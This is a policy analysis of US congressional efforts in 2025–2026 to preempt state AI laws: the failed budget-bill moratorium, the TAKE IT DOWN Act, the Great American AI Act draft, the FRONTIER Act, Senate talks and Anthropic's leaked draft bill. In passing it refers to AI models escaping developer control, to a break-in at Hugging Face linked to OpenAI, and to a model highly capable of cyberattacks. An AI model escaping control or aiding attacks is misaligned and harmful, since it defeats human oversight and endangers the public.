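### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause imposed no federal duties in return. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected in a newspaper essay that June and asked Congress for transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

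Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the rules on what a budget bill may contain. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was not satisfied. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI copies of their voices. She was also a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms protect minors from harm. The Senate had passed that bill 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House had not passed it.

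At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The block would last five years, and states could keep laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses. A state law would lose this exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. California later required companion chatbots to give minors reminders. Because that rule burdens only AI companies, a company could have argued that the exemption did not apply.

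Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar complaint in the committee's statement *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Parents, school districts and states were suing social media companies over harm to children, and she thought the deal would give Meta and TikTok a way out of those lawsuits. She and Senator Edward Markey filed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

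Blackburn then abandoned her own compromise and joined Cantwell. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The 99 votes to strike the clause overstate the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike it, because once Blackburn withdrew her support, the clause was going to lose and its supporters gained nothing by going on record for it. Several of the 99 senators were seeking preemption again within months.

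Concern for children and performers helped defeat the moratorium, because those were Blackburn's stated reasons and the deal depended on her. Other objections mattered too. Seventeen Republican governors had written to defend their states' authority, and some senators feared their states would lose broadband money. Catastrophic risk played a much smaller part, although the moratorium would have blocked the frontier AI bills then before the California and New York legislatures.

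The compromise was also a poor trade, because it offered child-safety advocates only the survival of laws they already had, and on uncertain terms.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 19 May 2025, six weeks before that vote, the president signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the Senate had passed without objection and the House by 409 votes to 2. The Act allows up to two years in prison for publishing a sexual image of an identifiable adult without consent, and up to three for publishing one of a minor, whether the image is real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalize those that do not. Sexual deepfakes now have all four marks of rank in federal law, from mention to enforcement, while catastrophic risk has no comparable federal law.

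The act's lead sponsors, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, in 2026 became two of the three main Senate negotiators on catastrophic risk. They finished one law and stalled on the other, so personal or party hostility cannot fully explain the deadlock. The subjects differed in several ways. Victims of deepfakes could testify, the large platforms supported the act, and it cancelled no state law. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete lawful images, but the act still passed.

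Being narrow is not enough by itself, though. The DEFIANCE Act deals with the same harm and stalled in the House.

### A second failed vehicle

Supporters of preemption tried again in September 2025, when Cruz released a "light-touch" framework that could have overridden state rules and a bill for a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies test products under relaxed federal rules (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). House leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up. In December the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law.

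Supporters of preemption had thus failed in one year to attach it to either the budget or the defense bill, both of which Congress had to pass. That fits Krutz's finding that leaders seldom attach prominent measures to omnibus bills. By then governors, attorneys general and parents' groups were watching for a preemption clause.

### Two packages in March 2026

Blackburn published a discussion draft in March 2026 that came closer than any other federal text to putting every AI harm in one bill. It combined:

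- the Kids Online Safety Act and rules for chatbots that minors use
- a federal right for people to control AI copies of their voice and likeness
- a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users
- risk plans for frontier developers, and a federal program to evaluate advanced models
- company reports on jobs lost to AI
- repeal of Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post

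In exchange, states would lose their laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models and most of their laws on digital copies of people. Blackburn had learned from the 2025 compromise and offered child-safety advocates and performers new federal rights instead of exemptions. But every addition also brought opponents. For example, repealing Section 230 gives small web forums with no interest in AI a reason to fight the whole bill.

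The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March. It asked Congress to give parents more control over what children do with AI, protect households from the electricity costs of data centers, guard against censorship, and consider protection for performers. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. Under the framework, states could not regulate the development of AI or punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, but they could keep general laws on fraud and child protection. The framework asked for little on frontier models beyond ensuring that national security agencies had enough technical expertise to understand them.

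The framework therefore offered mostly child safety in exchange for preemption, whereas Blackburn's draft also offered creators' rights and frontier duties. A week later Cantwell told AI & Tech Brief that she was "committed" to a federal standard and wanted one that made AI safe and reliable, respected people's work and did not endanger national security (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). That left room for a deal, but at a hearing on children's screen time, where experts testified that companion apps were riskier for children than social media, she said that Congress "cannot tell states to stand down from protecting their kids" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*).

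### The Great American AI Act

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than any before it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the announcement changed minds, above all among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. In early June the president signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

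On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

| Harm | Duty on companies or individuals | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire a licensed auditor, report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million a day |
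| Fraud and impersonation of officials | No new prohibition | Heavier punishment for existing crimes that use AI |
| Lost jobs | Say in mass-layoff notices when AI was a "substantial factor", and estimate its share | No new one in the summary |
| Cyberattacks | Give maintainers of critical open-source software access to frontier models | None in the summary |
| Biased decisions, unsafe chatbots | None | None |

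Most duties in the first row fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The draft defines catastrophic risk using California's figures of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its enforcement is much tougher than that of California's SB 53. A developer that broke the rules for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The draft also requires outside audits, which SB 53 does not. It authorizes $100 million a year for the federal center that would license the auditors, although a later spending bill would have to provide the money.

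The draft devotes much space to jobs but does little to protect them. Its workforce title has 22 sections, and only one, on layoff notices, puts a duty on private employers. The others fund education, collect data, run forecasting contests and order reports. Although the draft is broad, its sections on frontier models matter most to many developers and users of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

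In return, states would lose for three years any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain, as would general laws and ordinary lawsuits. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, the lost laws would include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the sponsors would replace with federal duties. They would also include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks in AI-generated content.

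Those last two laws address present harms. Writers and musicians use training-data summaries to find out whether a developer has copied their work, and watermarks help people recognize fakes. The draft would replace the first law with a federal pilot program to design a template for documenting models, but it would not require developers to publish summaries like California's. This is the clearest case in any federal text of a proposal to give up a rule on a present harm in a deal whose main benefit is a frontier provision. The loss is partly temporary, because the ban on state laws would expire after three years, while the federal duties would continue.

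### Who objected to the draft

The bill's opponents included industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Its 22 sections on work evidently did not win over labor groups, perhaps because 21 of those sections place no requirements on employers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported on the day the draft was released that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

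Groups worried about catastrophic risk were among the loudest opponents of a draft built around that risk. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. ARI had already been running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Massachusetts progressives also pressed her to change course. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded that its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

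Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said that states had already done far more on present harms such as child safety and consumer protection. This is a fair criticism of what the draft omits, but a weaker objection to preemption, because most state child-safety laws govern the use of AI and would have remained in force.

The boundary between development and use is not always clear, however. If a state required companies to train companion chatbots not to encourage suicide, it would be regulating a product that children use by telling developers how to build a model. A company could plausibly ask a court to treat the requirement as a rule on development.

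### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors split their proposal instead of building an omnibus. On 23 July they introduced the parts that fell mainly to the committee overseeing commerce as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. They left out the workforce title.

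The new bill kept the published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, and put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. It also narrowed the preemption clause, which won over at least one opponent. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, Capitol Releases reported.

The FRONTIER Act's incident rules improve on those in California's SB 53 in one important way. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by someone who is not a lawyer. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted, though it falls outside SB 53's clause on loss of control. A full comparison would also weigh this gain against whatever the states lose.

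The June draft protected AI workers who reported violations from retaliation, with double back pay as a remedy. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI complained that the new bill gave whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. Whistleblower protection is employment law, which belongs to a different House committee, so the omission may be a side effect of splitting the draft. ARI's other objection was to the preemption that remained.

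House leaders sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It was still pending there as of September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### The Senate talks

Senate negotiators Cruz, Klobuchar and majority leader John Thune worked on a bill that would go further than the FRONTIER Act in at least one respect. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on accounts from congressional aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but no text was public, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

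Cruz described the subject of the talks as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which concern misuse more than loss of control. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The main dispute was over who would run those tests. Gold (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that senators also disagreed about how far the bill should go.

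Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the midterm elections essentially gone. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Child safety did not cause that breakdown, but it may have kept the bill from getting an earlier committee vote. Cruz had scheduled one before the August recess and cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. This is the most direct statement in the congressional record of 2024 to 2026 that one AI harm displaced another on the calendar. His stated reason may not be the real one. Cruz had no agreed bill in September, so he probably had none in July, and child safety is a respectable reason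 to postpone a vote that might fail. Even so, if the committee had met in July, members would have had to settle their differences on the record two months before the warnings from inside Anthropic made the subject urgent.

Subjects other than catastrophic risk also lost out. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reports that as the Senate began its last week before the midterms, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass was a weak one on electricity costs. Oversight was easier to start than legislation, and Senator Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP.

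### Two Democratic proposals on 7 October

On 7 October Cantwell published six principles for governing frontier AI. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasizes the proposed federal role in testing. The principles mainly concern catastrophic risk, though the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as an answer to "catastrophic risks and other AI harms".

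On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability spares legislators from ranking harms in advance. Someone hurt by a chatbot and someone wrongly refused a loan by software can both sue, and the award depends on the damage. Liability works less well for catastrophic risks. A company that contributed to a pandemic could not pay for the damage, and when a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, nobody has an injury to sue over. The two Democratic proposals would therefore work better together than either would alone.

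Neither had the force of a bill with Republican sponsors, and a familiar objection quickly followed. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws, because he considered a patchwork of rules costly and confusing (Londono 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*).

### Anthropic's bill text

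In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's proposed framework, which would give governments power to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic also wanted any preemption to be "surgical", leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports.

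On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

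Anthropic's draft bill would preempt state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do.

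The critics Hashim quotes came from the safety side. The evaluators would need no license, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the bill would not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the bill would probably make a frontier model harder to stop than under existing law.

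Hashim also considers the draft's rules better than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, models that break out of containment, and AI that automates AI research. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the field changed, only Congress could strengthen the rules, because the states would no longer be able to.

Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In early December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

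### What the packages traded

| Package | State laws it would cancel | What it offered in return | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years and then five | Exemptions for some laws on children and creators | Dead since the 99–1 vote |
| Blackburn's draft | Catastrophic-risk and most digital-copy laws | Rules on children, creators, jobs and frontier models | Discussion draft |
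| White House framework | Laws on AI development and on developers' liability for others' misuse | Child-safety measures, almost nothing on frontier models | Recommendations |
| Great American AI Act | Laws on model development, for three years | Frontier duties, audits, layoff notices | Discussion draft, partly continued in the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier laws | Audits, incident reports, a new federal office | No House floor vote |
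| Senate negotiators' draft | AI laws, scope unknown | Duty of care, power to block models | No public text |
| Democratic proposals | No agreed terms | Mandatory standards, testing, easier lawsuits | Principles and a draft |
| Anthropic's text | Frontier laws and the power to suspend models | Unlicensed evaluators, blocking through a court | Under revision |

Frontier provisions did become what supporters of preemption had to offer in return, or at least part of it. In 2025 Cruz and his allies offered no federal duties and lost. In 2026 every bipartisan text combined preemption with duties on frontier developers, and Anthropic said publicly that it would accept preemption only with strong duties. The preemption that supporters could get also narrowed, from a block on most state AI laws to one aimed mainly at laws on frontier models.

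The sequence does not prove that anyone wrote the duties to get preemption. After Mythos, members of both parties had their own reasons to want rules on frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan may have wanted the duties for their own sake and included preemption to win Republican votes, which would have produced the same text.

State laws have also changed which federal bills are worth accepting. Salib's advice to take the bill on offer assumed that the alternative was no law. If the FRONTIER Act fails now, the laws of California, New York and Illinois remain, and stronger ones may follow, since California published tougher recommendations in November. A federal frontier provision therefore has to be better than those laws. This helps to explain why safety groups fought bills on the harm they care about most.

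Objections over present harms had their clearest effect in 2025, when they helped to defeat the moratorium. The 2026 bills mostly avoided such objections by leaving laws on children, civil rights and the use of AI to the states. Those bills were held up by disagreement over who tests frontier models, who may block them, and whether states may go further than Congress. Child safety was first a reason to oppose preemption and then an exemption from it, and later it competed with preemption for time in Cruz's committee.

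### After the midterms

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Smith and colleagues do not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws, but think a federal standard and tougher oversight may follow. The FRONTIER Act will die unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but committee work would start over.

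Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, who led the fight against the moratorium, is in line to take it and would then decide which AI bills get a committee vote. Democrats will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact a law, and the White House has wanted preemption since 2025. Bargaining over state laws will probably continue, with Democrats able to ask for more in return.
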